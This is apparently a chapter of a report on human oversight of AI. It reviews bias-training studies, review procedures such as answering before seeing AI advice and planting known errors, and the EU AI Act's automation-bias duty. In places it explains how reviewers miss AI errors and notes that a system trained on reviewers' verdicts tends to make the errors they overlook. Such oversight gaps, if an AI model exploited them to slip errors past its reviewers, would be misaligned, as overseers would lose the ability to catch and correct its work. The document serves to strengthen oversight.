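Most trials test people straight after the training, with the same kinds of problem. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, looked for studies that tested whether the effects lasted or carried over to other situations. Of the 52 articles they screened, only 12 tested retention after at least two weeks, and none of those waited longer than 12 weeks. Only one met their strict standard for testing transfer, which required measuring people's behaviour in a realistic situation outside the training, without telling them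 what was being measured. They left out studies that only gave people new questions similar to the ones they had practised on.

Eleven of the 12 studies tested games or videos, often the same few games, and most of these covered biases that matter to military intelligence analysts. In most of them, the games still had an effect at the later test. But in one experiment, the benefit of a slideshow or a game alone shrank within four weeks, while the benefit of using both lasted. In another, games that had worked better than a training video on the day of training were no better than the video 12 weeks later. Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence that training substantially helps people make better decisions in real life.

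Testing people right after training can also hide a failure to transfer what they learned to other subjects. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment from 1991 in which people learned about the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are more reliable than small ones, through examples from one of two subject areas. Right after the lesson, they applied the principle equally well in both areas, but two weeks later they did better in the area their examples came from. They seem to have remembered the principle partly through the examples.

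Aczel and colleagues tried to prevent this by teaching through analogies. Students compared different-looking stories that involved the same bias, worked out what the stories had in common, recalled times they had made the mistake themselves and planned how to avoid it. The researchers randomly assigned 154 Hungarian students to one of two training groups or a group with no training. Each training session lasted three hours. One training group learned about some biases through analogies and the rest through an ordinary presentation, and the other did the reverse.

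Four weeks later, the students who had learned through analogies were better than untrained students at avoiding four statistical errors, taken together, including ignoring base rates and sample size. They showed no detectable improvement in anchoring, framing, overconfidence, outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) or the sunk cost fallacy (continuing something because of what one has already spent on it). Students who had only heard the presentation did not do significantly better than untrained students on any of these.

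Those failures are weaker evidence than they look, because each bias was measured with a single question. With about 50 students per group, the difference between two groups in the share who answer a question correctly has a margin of error of roughly 19 percentage points. The average effect in the meta-analysis would raise that share by about 10 points on a typical question, so a study of this size would usually miss it even if the training worked.

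Korteling and colleagues attribute the poor record of training to the structure of the brain. They argue that information entering a neural network changes its connections and cannot be deleted, so an irrelevant number will always have some influence on a later estimate. This may be why anchoring still affects people who know about it. But people can correct for a persistent influence, as they do when they measure the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion and find them equal, though they still look unequal. Training can therefore succeed if it teaches people when to check their judgments.

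### An hour's training and a decision weeks later

The most favourable laboratory evidence comes from *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), which reports two experiments with 481 people in Pittsburgh. Each person either played a detective game for about an hour or watched a half-hour video. The game put players in situations that invite a bias, such as testing a suspicion about a character. Players then learned how biased their choices had been and received practice problems. The video explained the same biases and how to avoid them, but viewers made no decisions and got no feedback.

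The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character when their situation explains it better. The second covered anchoring, representativeness and the assumption that other people think the way we do. The table shows how far average bias scores fell from their level before training.

| | Straight after training | 8 or 12 weeks later |
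|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% |

These are large effects for such short training, but there was no untrained group, so some of the drop in bias may come from having taken the test before. Korteling and colleagues describe a later study in which people who watched an unrelated video were also less biased eight weeks later, though they improved less than people who had played the games. The evidence that the game worked better than the training video is stronger, because Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to one or the other. Some of the researchers had helped make the game, but an outside group checked their analysis.

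The game taught players about confirmation bias with three kinds of problem, and the tests also included three other kinds. Two months later, players had improved on the untaught kinds at least as much as on the taught ones. Morewedge and colleagues take this as evidence that the training generalised. The result is a little surprising, since one would expect the lessons to help most with the problems they covered. Practice at taking tests, or a general increase in caution, could produce the same pattern.

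*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the same game changed a decision that players had no reason to connect with it. It is the only study of transfer that met Korteling and colleagues' standard. Business students in Paris signed up for sessions of the game and also had to solve a business case in an ordinary class taught by someone else. Some happened to have played before that class and others had not. The case, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, put them in charge of a racing team whose engine sometimes failed. They could race, which looked profitable, or withdraw at a considerable cost. One graph showed the temperatures at which the engine had failed, with no clear pattern. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, showed the temperatures of the races without a failure. Students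 had to compare the two to see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

Most students in both groups chose to race, but the share was lower among the 182 trained students (58.8%) than among the 108 untrained students (72.2%). If the game caused the difference, it led about one trained student in seven to a better decision, which would be impressive for a game played days or weeks earlier.

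Accounts of this result disagree about its size. Sellier and colleagues wrote that trained students were 29% less likely to race, but their percentages give a relative reduction of 19%, which is the figure in the abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the journal's website. Korteling and colleagues mistook the 19% for the share of students who benefited, and called that share too low to count as substantial transfer. The share is actually 13%, but whether that is substantial depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. An organisation would have good reason to pay for an hour's training if it could prevent one disastrous approval in seven.

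The students were not randomly assigned, and those who had already trained scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection. That probably doesn't explain the result, because reflection scores, grades and business school admission test scores did not predict who chose to race. The difference also remained among the 94 students who played within three days before or after the class (48.0% of trained students chose to race, against 72.7% of untrained students). But Sellier and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with random assignment.

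The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Among the 57 students who had played at least six weeks before the class, 63.2% chose to race. Sellier and colleagues note that this does not differ significantly from the 56.8% among students who had played more recently. But it also does not differ significantly from the 72.2% among untrained students, since the 9-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points.

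It is also unclear what the students had learned. In their written explanations, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (an average of 1.45 versus 2.07). They did not give significantly more arguments against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature. The game may have made them harder to persuade without making them better at finding the decisive evidence. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence didn't account for the result, but the right answer in this case was not to race, so students who had become warier of every risky choice would also have done well. A second version of the case, with data that favoured racing, would show whether this had happened. The answer matters for oversight because general wariness can lead people to reject correct answers from a system that is usually right.

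### Forecasting training

The Good Judgment Project tested the effect of training on forecasts, where nobody could look up the answer. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers for tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence agencies, and asked them to estimate the probability of events such as elections, wars and treaties. They randomly assigned some forecasters to a short course on probability that included starting from base rates, averaging several estimates and reviewing why earlier forecasts had gone wrong.

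Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) reported that this course, which took less than an hour, improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of four yearly tournaments. The Brier score measures average squared error, so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A 10% improvement would take an untrained forecaster from 0.20 to 0.18. That is about the same as going from making every prediction with 72% confidence and being right 72% of the time to doing so with 76% confidence and being right 76% of the time.

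The gain is small, but the test was much harder than a questionnaire. The questions were new and covered dozens of countries, and the answers arrived weeks or months after the training. This is better evidence of transfer than the laboratory studies provide, but it only covers forecasting, and the forecasters knew that someone was scoring them, used the methods regularly and found out whether they had been right.

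Training can improve forecasters' scores by making their judgments less erratic, without making them less biased. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects in data from forecasting tournaments and found that much of the improvement from training came from reduced noise, even though the training was meant to counter biases. An organisation that pools hundreds of ratings would gain little from training that mainly made its raters more consistent, because pooling already averages out much of the inconsistency.

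### Why knowing about a bias may not help

People can learn to recognise biases well and still be bad at avoiding them. In Morewedge and colleagues' first experiment, scores for identifying biases in examples rose from 35 to 69 out of 100 among people who watched the video, and from 36 to 59 among those who played the game. Yet the game reduced people's own biases by more than twice as much as the video did. Professional training can leave the same gap. Morewedge and colleagues cite studies in which doctors were swayed as easily as patients by whether a treatment's results were given as survival or death rates, and in which philosophers trained in logic reversed their judgements of moral dilemmas as readily as other academics.

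One obstacle is the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross, who named it in 2002, found that people still defended their flattering views of themselves as accurate after reading about the bias that usually produces such views. People judge whether others are biased by their behavior, but they check themselves by introspection, which misses most biases. A reviewer who has learned about anchoring but doesn't feel anchored may therefore conclude that the warning applies only to her colleagues.

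Intelligence doesn't remove the bias blind spot, the tendency to think oneself less biased than others. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) asked students how prone they and others were to several classic biases, then tested them on those biases. Most students thought themselves less biased than their peers, and those with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots. Students who lacked the blind spot did no better at avoiding the biases themselves, though an able student might be right to think that she makes fewer errors than average.

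The training studies measure the bias blind spot, among other things, by asking people to rate their own susceptibility to bias and other people's. Someone who has just learned that everyone is biased can give humbler ratings without reasoning any better. In Sellier and colleagues' study, trained students scored half a standard deviation lower on this scale than untrained ones. This humility may still make people easier to teach. Irene Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) found that people with a large blind spot took less notice of advice and learned less from training against a different bias.

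Intelligence protects people from some of the other biases. In experiments that Stanovich and West published in 2008, more intelligent students did better at the card task and at judging whether an argument was valid when they disliked its conclusion, but they were no less prone to anchoring, framing, outcome bias or favouring their own side. Stanovich and West suggested that ability helps when people notice that a problem calls for careful thought and know the relevant rule. Someone who sees only one version of a question about survival rates can't tell that the wording is affecting her. This fits the results on AI advice, where scores on a short intelligence test predicted who would resist a chatbot's wrong answers to trick problems. An organisation can therefore reduce some errors by hiring more intelligent reviewers, but it shouldn't expect them to be less attached to their own conclusions.

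Learning about biases could plausibly do harm if people apply it mainly to those they disagree with, but there is less evidence for this than the idea's popularity suggests, particularly since the finding that numerate people read data in a more partisan way failed to replicate. In a 2007 essay, *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, Yudkowsky recalls telling his mother that experts who claim to be 99% sure are often wrong. He hurriedly added that she should apply this to herself as well as to people she disagreed with, and she replied that she was going to use it all the time. In the trials that Swaryandini and colleagues pooled, training on average made people less biased on the tasks it targeted, but most of the trials didn't test how students treated their opponents' arguments, so the harm could exist without showing up in the average.

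### Training in the rationalist community

Members of the rationalist community are unusually committed to overcoming their biases. The community grew up around Yudkowsky's essays and the forum LessWrong, and it overlaps with the field of AI safety. If years of deliberate effort could free people from bias, this group would be a natural place to look for evidence.

The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit, has run multi-day workshops that teach techniques for planning, noticing one's own motives and examining disagreements. In its 2015 longitudinal study, it surveyed people before a workshop and about a year later. Participants reported improvements in areas such as life satisfaction.

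The study had no control group, so it can't separate the workshop's effect from everything else that happened that year. People often sign up for such a workshop when they are dissatisfied with something, and many would have felt better a year later anyway. Participants had also paid for the workshop and given up several days for it, which gave them a motive to believe it worked. The results come mainly from self-reports, which are poor evidence about bias because people are bad at judging their own. A convincing test would admit half of the applicants by lottery and, a year later, give both groups the same decisions to make without telling them it was a test, as Sellier and colleagues did with the business case.

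The workshops may work despite the lack of good evidence, since they are longer than the training in almost any published trial and involve far more practice. But they aren't proof that dedicated people escape the ordinary limits, and a developer shouldn't treat its staff's attendance as a safeguard.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The training that works best gives people decisions to make and immediate feedback on them. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* compares a lecture on bias to a swimming lesson without a pool. Feedback matters partly because, as the meta-analysis team explained to the University of Queensland, people tend to remember the times when they were right.

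Weather forecasters are the standard example of feedback improving judgment. They give a probability of rain every day and learn the next day whether it rained, and their probabilities are very accurate. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, credit this to continual, unambiguous feedback, though they call the evidence less conclusive than that from university courses. The skill is narrow, however, and Morewedge and colleagues cite a study in which weather forecasters were overconfident about general-knowledge questions, like everyone else.

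Training can quickly reduce bias on narrow tasks. *Adieu Bias* describes an experiment in which French speakers received a short explanation of the bat-and-ball problem and two other classic problems. Afterwards most of them solved new problems with the same structure, and many gave the right answer as their first, intuitive response. So training can change people's intuitions as well as how they check them. But participants took the test in the same session, just after the explanations had shown them what to look for.

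People seem to need both a general rule and varied examples of it to reason better on tasks they haven't practised. Axt and To describe an experiment in which neither lessons in abstract principles nor worked examples improved logical reasoning on their own, but the two together did. Long courses also have some effect. Social science students improved more in statistical reasoning at university than students of the humanities or natural sciences, presumably because they kept applying statistics to everyday questions in their degrees.

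According to EducationHQ, the educational psychologist John Sweller has argued that no teaching method is known to produce critical thinking, and that people think critically about a subject when they know a lot about it. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. The forecasting course improved judgements about many subjects without teaching people any of them, and *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) reports a benefit from ordinary classes in a field experiment. But Sweller's argument is still useful for deciding what to teach first. A reviewer of AI-written code who spends a day learning how the system tends to fail, and which tests expose those failures, will probably catch more errors than one who spends the day learning the names of biases.

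### Whether overseers can get this kind of training

Some oversight work could meet these conditions. People who rate AI answers or approve an agent's actions make hundreds of similar judgements. Their employer can mix in items with known answers and tell them at once when they get one wrong. Such training would resemble the detective game more than a lecture, and it would use the task people already do, so it would depend little on transfer.

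Even then, keeping the practice short would mean including a larger share of bad actions than real work has. If 1% of real actions are bad, a reviewer has to look at about 5,000 of them to see 50 bad ones. If an employer raised the share to 20% for practice, 250 would be enough. But reviewers who get used to finding something wrong in every fifth item might lose the habit after weeks of real work, where bad actions are much rarer.

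The errors reviewers need to catch also change, so a course built around last year's system teaches them to spot mistakes that its successor may no longer make. If developers train the new system on those reviewers' verdicts, the errors that remain will tend to be those the reviewers miss. Weather forecasters can keep learning because the weather doesn't change in response to what they learn. Reviewers need to transfer their skill to unfamiliar errors repeatedly, and training has its weakest record on transfer. No study in Korteling and colleagues' review followed people for longer than 12 weeks, and a reviewer may be working with a different model by then.

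People who decide whether to release a system get much less practice and feedback. Results from the forecasting course suggest that an hour on base rates and calibration would still do them some good, and it takes so little time that there is little reason not to offer it. But it would be a mistake to let them take bigger risks because they had attended.

Where nobody can check a system's work, trainers would have to give people feedback on easier problems and hope that the lesson carried over to harder ones. They could partly test whether it does by training people on problems just within human ability, then measuring their bias on problems that only specialists can solve. The specialists would supply the known answers, and the trainees would stand in for overseers who know less than the system they are judging.

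## Review procedures and legal duties meant to counter bias

An organisation can also change the review procedure rather than train the reviewers. It can decide what reviewers see first, what they have to write down and how many of them look at each case. Such procedures don't depend on anyone remembering a lesson months later and applying it to an unfamiliar problem, which is where training has its weakest record.

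Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, reviewed 100 experiments on two approaches to reducing bias. They reserve the term "debiasing" for training, warnings and feedback, which try to change how the decision-maker thinks. The other approach, choice architecture, means redesigning the decision, or how its information appears, so that people choose better without extra effort. For example, Iris Bohnet, Alexandra van Geen and Max Bazerman found that recruiters showed less gender bias when they compared candidates side by side than when they assessed them one at a time. Seeing candidates together drew the recruiters' attention to how each had performed.

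Of the 100 experiments, 32 tested debiasing, 62 tested choice architecture and six combined them. Both approaches reduced every type of bias in the review, but no experiment compared the two directly, so it is unclear which works better. Choice architecture has better evidence from outside the laboratory. Researchers ran 22 of its 62 experiments in the field, compared with five of the 32 on debiasing, and its experiments had about ten times as many participants on average.

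Fasolo and colleagues offer propositions for others to test rather than a comparison of debiasing and choice architecture. They expect debiasing to suit decisions that are complex, uncertain or at an early stage, because people can apply the same way of thinking to new problems. They expect choice architecture to suit stable, simpler decisions where someone has already worked out the best option and can, for instance, make it the default.

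Setting a default to the right answer requires knowing that answer beforehand, which is a problem for AI oversight because a developer that already knew which outputs were good wouldn't need a reviewer. But a default can also be chosen according to which mistake would do less harm. If an AI agent asks to delete a database and nobody replies, it should leave the database alone, whether or not deleting it would have been right. Several other procedures also work without anyone knowing the answer beforehand.

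### Considering the opposite

The most common thinking strategy in Fasolo and colleagues' review is to ask people why their first view might be wrong. It targets confirmation bias and anchoring, since people with an answer in mind tend to think of evidence that fits it. In one experiment, participants acting as auditors had to write a counter-explanation before they judged other people's sales forecasts. In another, by Rosanna Nagtegaal and colleagues (2020), considering the opposite corrected anchoring in evaluations of employees' performance.

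Instructions to avoid bias can work better when they give people something specific to do. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. Telling participants to be as objective as possible had no effect on their bias. Their bias fell when they were told to ask themselves whether they would have rated the same study as highly if its results had favoured the other side.

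The benefit to a reviewer of AI output should come mainly from what she checks next. When a reviewer comparing the two Lojban translations asks what would be true if GPT-4 were wrong, she has a reason to look up the two words that differ instead of the words they share.

An objection alone is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose a reviewer can think of a serious objection to 90% of wrong answers and to 60% of right ones. She is then only 1.5 times as likely to find one when the answer is wrong as when it is right. If the system is right 75% of the time, an objection should lower her confidence in its answer to 67%, and she should still accept the answer unless she can check whether the objection holds. Asking reviewers to list objections on a form without giving them time to follow up would mostly make them more doubtful of everything. Something similar happened when Recchia and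 colleagues had people read arguments for both answers. Participants became more sceptical of the model but not significantly more accurate.

### Recording an answer before seeing the AI's

Cognitive forcing makes a reviewer think before accepting AI advice. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes the versions that Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested. Depending on the version, people had to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, had to wait for it, or could choose whether and when to see it. Deciding first should protect against anchoring, because the reviewer forms a view before the AI's answer can influence it.

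Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that these procedures significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing people an explanation of the AI's recommendation. But users disliked the most effective procedures the most, so reviewers who could choose their own tools would probably drop them. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

A trial with doctors produced a much less encouraging result. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The article calls the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, then made it fail. Its advice was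 right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the sound and the accompanying picture also came from different recordings, a further sign of malfunction.

Half the participants saw the AI's advice before answering. The other half first classified each recording on their own, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The second group's unaided answers did not get significantly worse, so harder recordings don't explain the fall. Participants in this group had often answered correctly and then switched to a wrong answer after seeing the advice.

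In the last block, where all the advice was wrong, participants who answered before seeing it got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Accuracy in this block directly measures how well people resisted bad advice, which is what cognitive forcing is supposed to improve. But with 24 people in each group, the 13-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is poor evidence that answering first does harm. The groups did not differ overall, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

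Only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly whether it had changed. In the group that answered first, participants became less confident in their unaided answers, even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

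The doctors were reasonable to doubt themselves at first, because a much more accurate system is usually right when it disagrees with a doctor. That is still true if the doctor records her own answer before seeing the system's. If a doctor alone is right 75% of the time, the AI system is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 27% of cases.

Seven or more disagreements in ten cases should make anyone suspect a fault. The chance of that is about 0.6% while the system works properly, but if the system starts getting everything wrong, the same doctor will disagree with it on about 75% of cases. A busy doctor judging one case at a time is unlikely to keep count, but a computer can, because the procedure has stored her first answers. The hospital could also pool these records across its staff. If the system's accuracy fell to 60%, disagreements in 100 cases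 would rise from about 27 to about 45. Harder cases or tired doctors could cause a similar rise, so somebody would have to investigate.

First answers may therefore be more useful to the organisation than to the person who gives them. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to spot malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases at once. They add that answering unaided may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, although it takes longer.

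The trial differs from Buçinca and colleagues' experiment in too many ways to show why the results conflict. Its participants had medical training, knew the system's impressive record and saw the system fail suddenly and completely instead of making occasional errors. Such failures are also unusual. Still, the result shows that an organisation shouldn't rely on cognitive forcing before testing it on its own task.

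For some tasks, such as writing a 2,000-line program, a reviewer can't produce her own answer before she reads the AI's. She could still write down beforehand which tests the program must pass, which would at least stop the AI's code from influencing her idea of what to check.

### Withholding information that could bias the reviewer

Review procedures can prevent some bias by withholding information from the reviewer. In a well-known 2006 forensic study, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match years earlier. They told the experts that the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identification. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. Some laboratories now have examiners record the features of a crime-scene print before they see the suspect's.

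An organisation could similarly hide from its reviewers how confident the AI system claims to be, what an earlier reviewer decided, which manager is waiting for approval, or whether the work came from an AI system at all. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how that last detail affects reviewers. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers also saw a list of which of the student's five answers were right. For some teachers four were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested mark was too harsh, while for others only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggested mark was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark.

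When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an AI system. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, including their subject, county, age, education and experience, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Teachers therefore deferred more to a machine only when the suggested mark was too harsh, which doesn't support a general rule that people defer more to machines.

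The cause of this effect is uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of it to teachers seeing the AI grader as more able, but they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both situations. Teachers gave these ratings after marking, so the ratings may partly be justifications for their marks. The effect looked larger among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, though Goulas and colleagues advise caution about comparing these groups. The results don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology make safer overseers.

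Hiding the label that said who suggested the mark would have removed only a small part of the error. The suggested mark was three points off, and teachers left nearly half of that error in place even when they thought a colleague had suggested the mark and they had a list of the right answers. Anchoring on the suggested mark is a plausible reason, though no group marked the same work without a suggestion. If anchoring is the reason, hiding the mark itself would help far more than hiding who gave it.

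Withholding relevant information can also make a review worse. A reviewer who knows that an AI system wrote a legal brief has good reason to check whether the cited cases exist. An organisation should hide information that sways reviewers but doesn't help them judge the quality of the work, and it may have to run tests to identify that information.

### Independent reviewers

A second reviewer helps most when she makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss 30% of bad actions and their misses are independent, only 9% get past both. But suppose 20% of bad actions are of a kind that neither would ever catch, and each reviewer independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each still misses 30% in total, but about 21% get past both, and adding a third reviewer who also never catches that kind reduces this only to about 20%. Averaging judgments has the same limit, because adding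 people does not remove a bias they all share.

More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly flag 5% of good actions, independently of each other, and either can block an action, together they will block almost 10% of good actions.

Simple rules can make reviewers more independent of each other. Reviewers can record their verdicts before they talk, so that neither anchors the other. They can also use different methods, with one reading the code and the other running it. Antony recommends choosing reviewers with different interests to counter biases that come from what people want to be true. Many breast screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read each mammogram, although two people with the same training who look at the same image will share some blind spots.

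Fasolo and colleagues found only two experiments on group decisions, and both tested debiasing. Support for independent review of AI output therefore comes mostly from statistics and from practice in other fields.

Reviewers can also differ in how much of the system's work they see. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates three layers of oversight. A radiologist corrects a single AI-generated report, a developer watches for declining performance over many reports, and a compliance officer checks whether the hospital is meeting its legal obligations. In the heart-sound trial, a developer could notice a pattern that a doctor would miss, but too late to help the first patients.

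### Planting known errors

Reviewers become less willing to flag anything when real errors are rare. An organisation can counter this by adding deliberate errors to the material under review. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, then notifies the screener straight away that the weapon was not real.

Planted errors should help because they make errors more common and give reviewers feedback. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of searching with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets after they became rare again and the feedback stopped. The participants searched images in a laboratory, so it is unclear how long the benefit would last for someone who reads code every day.

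Planting errors also measures how many errors reviewers catch, which few other methods can do. Consultant Mark Neely proposes that any executive who relies on human review should be able to produce this figure. Neely (2026), *A human in the loop is not a control*, describes an untested review step as merely a signature and recommends setting thresholds at which the machine must defer. He offers no data on planted errors, but people missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, which illustrates the value of measuring.

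The share of planted errors that reviewers catch can also help estimate how many real errors they missed. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors and find 14 real ones, there were probably about 20 real errors, of which they missed six. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. If real errors are harder to spot and reviewers catch only 35% of them, there were about 40, and they missed 26. Real errors may well be harder to spot, because people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and an AI system trained on reviewers' verdicts will tend to make the kinds those reviewers overlook. A low catch rate on planted errors is therefore a strong sign that reviewers are missing real ones, but a high rate is weaker evidence that they are catching them.

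An organisation that tests reviewers with planted errors has to count how many good items they reject, since someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error. It also has to make sure that a planted error can do no damage if a reviewer approves it.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and medicine. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

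These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, and they found no explanation for this choice in the Act's legislative history. Overseers can also favour evidence that fits their own view (confirmation bias) or trust an algorithm too little. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, already goes beyond Article 14 by telling hospitals to guard against confirmation bias.

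The Act also puts the duty on the provider, which is odd because automation bias depends on more than the interface and instructions that the provider controls. Tiredness, workload and responsibility for the result also affect it, and those depend on the deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, which is a plausible reading of Article 26, but the text does not state it.

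Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the duty would be hard to enforce. One mistaken approval doesn't prove bias, because an unbiased overseer makes mistakes too. Proving it would require looking at many decisions and knowing which were right. Suppose a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% a provider might set as its fairness test. An overseer who approves the list may have trusted the system too much, or may reasonably think that a difference of one person means little. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and records, such as how many seconds each approval took.

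A provider could also protect itself by encouraging overseers to reject too many of the system's decisions. When overseers overturned good decisions, the harm would fall on the deployer and the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk because a human still makes the decision, even when that person is wrong to overrule the machine.

The duty does not apply if a provider itself decides that a system on the Act's list is not high-risk, for example because the system only supports an assessment that a person has already completed. But automation bias can lead people to defer to such a system, so that its output in effect becomes the decision.

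#### Whether awareness is a remedy

Awareness alone is unlikely to help much. Warning people about hindsight bias didn't reduce it, and learning to recognise biases helped people less than practice with feedback did. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment knew the model was sometimes wrong but still followed most of its wrong answers.

An overseer who took a warning about bias seriously still wouldn't know which outputs to doubt. She needs a way to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, such as a source to check or a test to run.

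Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat the duty as just a notice to put in the manual. They argue that because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, measures to raise awareness have to work, and if awareness isn't enough, providers and deployers should use whatever the evidence supports. They want the technical standards that spell out the Act's requirements to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including all the relevant biases. This would let the duty change as evidence accumulates, but it would also leave companies uncertain about what to do, since experiments on the best-known procedures have produced conflicting results.

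### Ben Green's objection and the case for keeping the duty

The legal scholars' criticisms suggest that the duty could be better written, but Ben Green makes a more fundamental criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He points out that many laws let governments use an algorithm on the condition that a person oversees the final decision. If people can't do this effectively, the condition makes things worse, because it reduces scrutiny of the algorithm without fixing its flaws. A welfare office that might never get permission to let a faulty algorithm cut people's benefits could get it by having an official approve each cut.

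Green proposes moving the burden to the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that case before approving the system. The agency could still use human reviewers, but it couldn't cite them as a safeguard without evidence.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a related proposal by the legal scholar Nicholson Price. He wants developers to test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples once it is in use. A system that is safe only if a specialist checks it is of little use to a clinic without one. Random audits work well for common faults. If more than 1% of outputs are faulty, a random sample of 300 has at least a 95% chance of including a faulty one, though the auditor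 still has to recognise it. But an audit happens after the system has acted, so it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a database.

Gaube and colleagues defend keeping a person who can step in to deal with risks that remain after technical safeguards, including unfair decisions that call for a judgement about values. They also warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to do so. According to a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene if they are to avoid this.

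The trial with doctors also offers some support for the duty. In the last block, the AI system was wrong every time, and people still got 58% of the cases right. Without people checking, every patient in that block would have received the wrong result. They would have done better with the system switched off, but someone first had to notice that it was failing.

Green's argument is strongest where a government would not use the algorithm unless it could cite a human reviewer as a safeguard. If the government would use it anyway, even a mediocre reviewer may prevent some harm. In both cases, it matters how many errors the reviewer catches, but a law that requires only awareness of bias does not require anyone to count them.

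### What a test of error detection would involve

Laux and Ruschemeier say that the "gold standard" would be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, though they doubt that lawmakers will demand anything so expensive. The right test depends on what the overseer is there to do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals:

1. **Handover.** The overseer takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. An organisation can test this with drills in which the system stops working without warning.
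2. **Error detection.** The overseer recognises bad outputs and decides whether to override them. This calls for planted errors, mixed with good outputs, in the software that overseers really use and at their normal workload.
3. **Synergy.** The person and the system together do better than either would alone. To test this, the organisation also has to measure how well the person does without the system and the system without the person.

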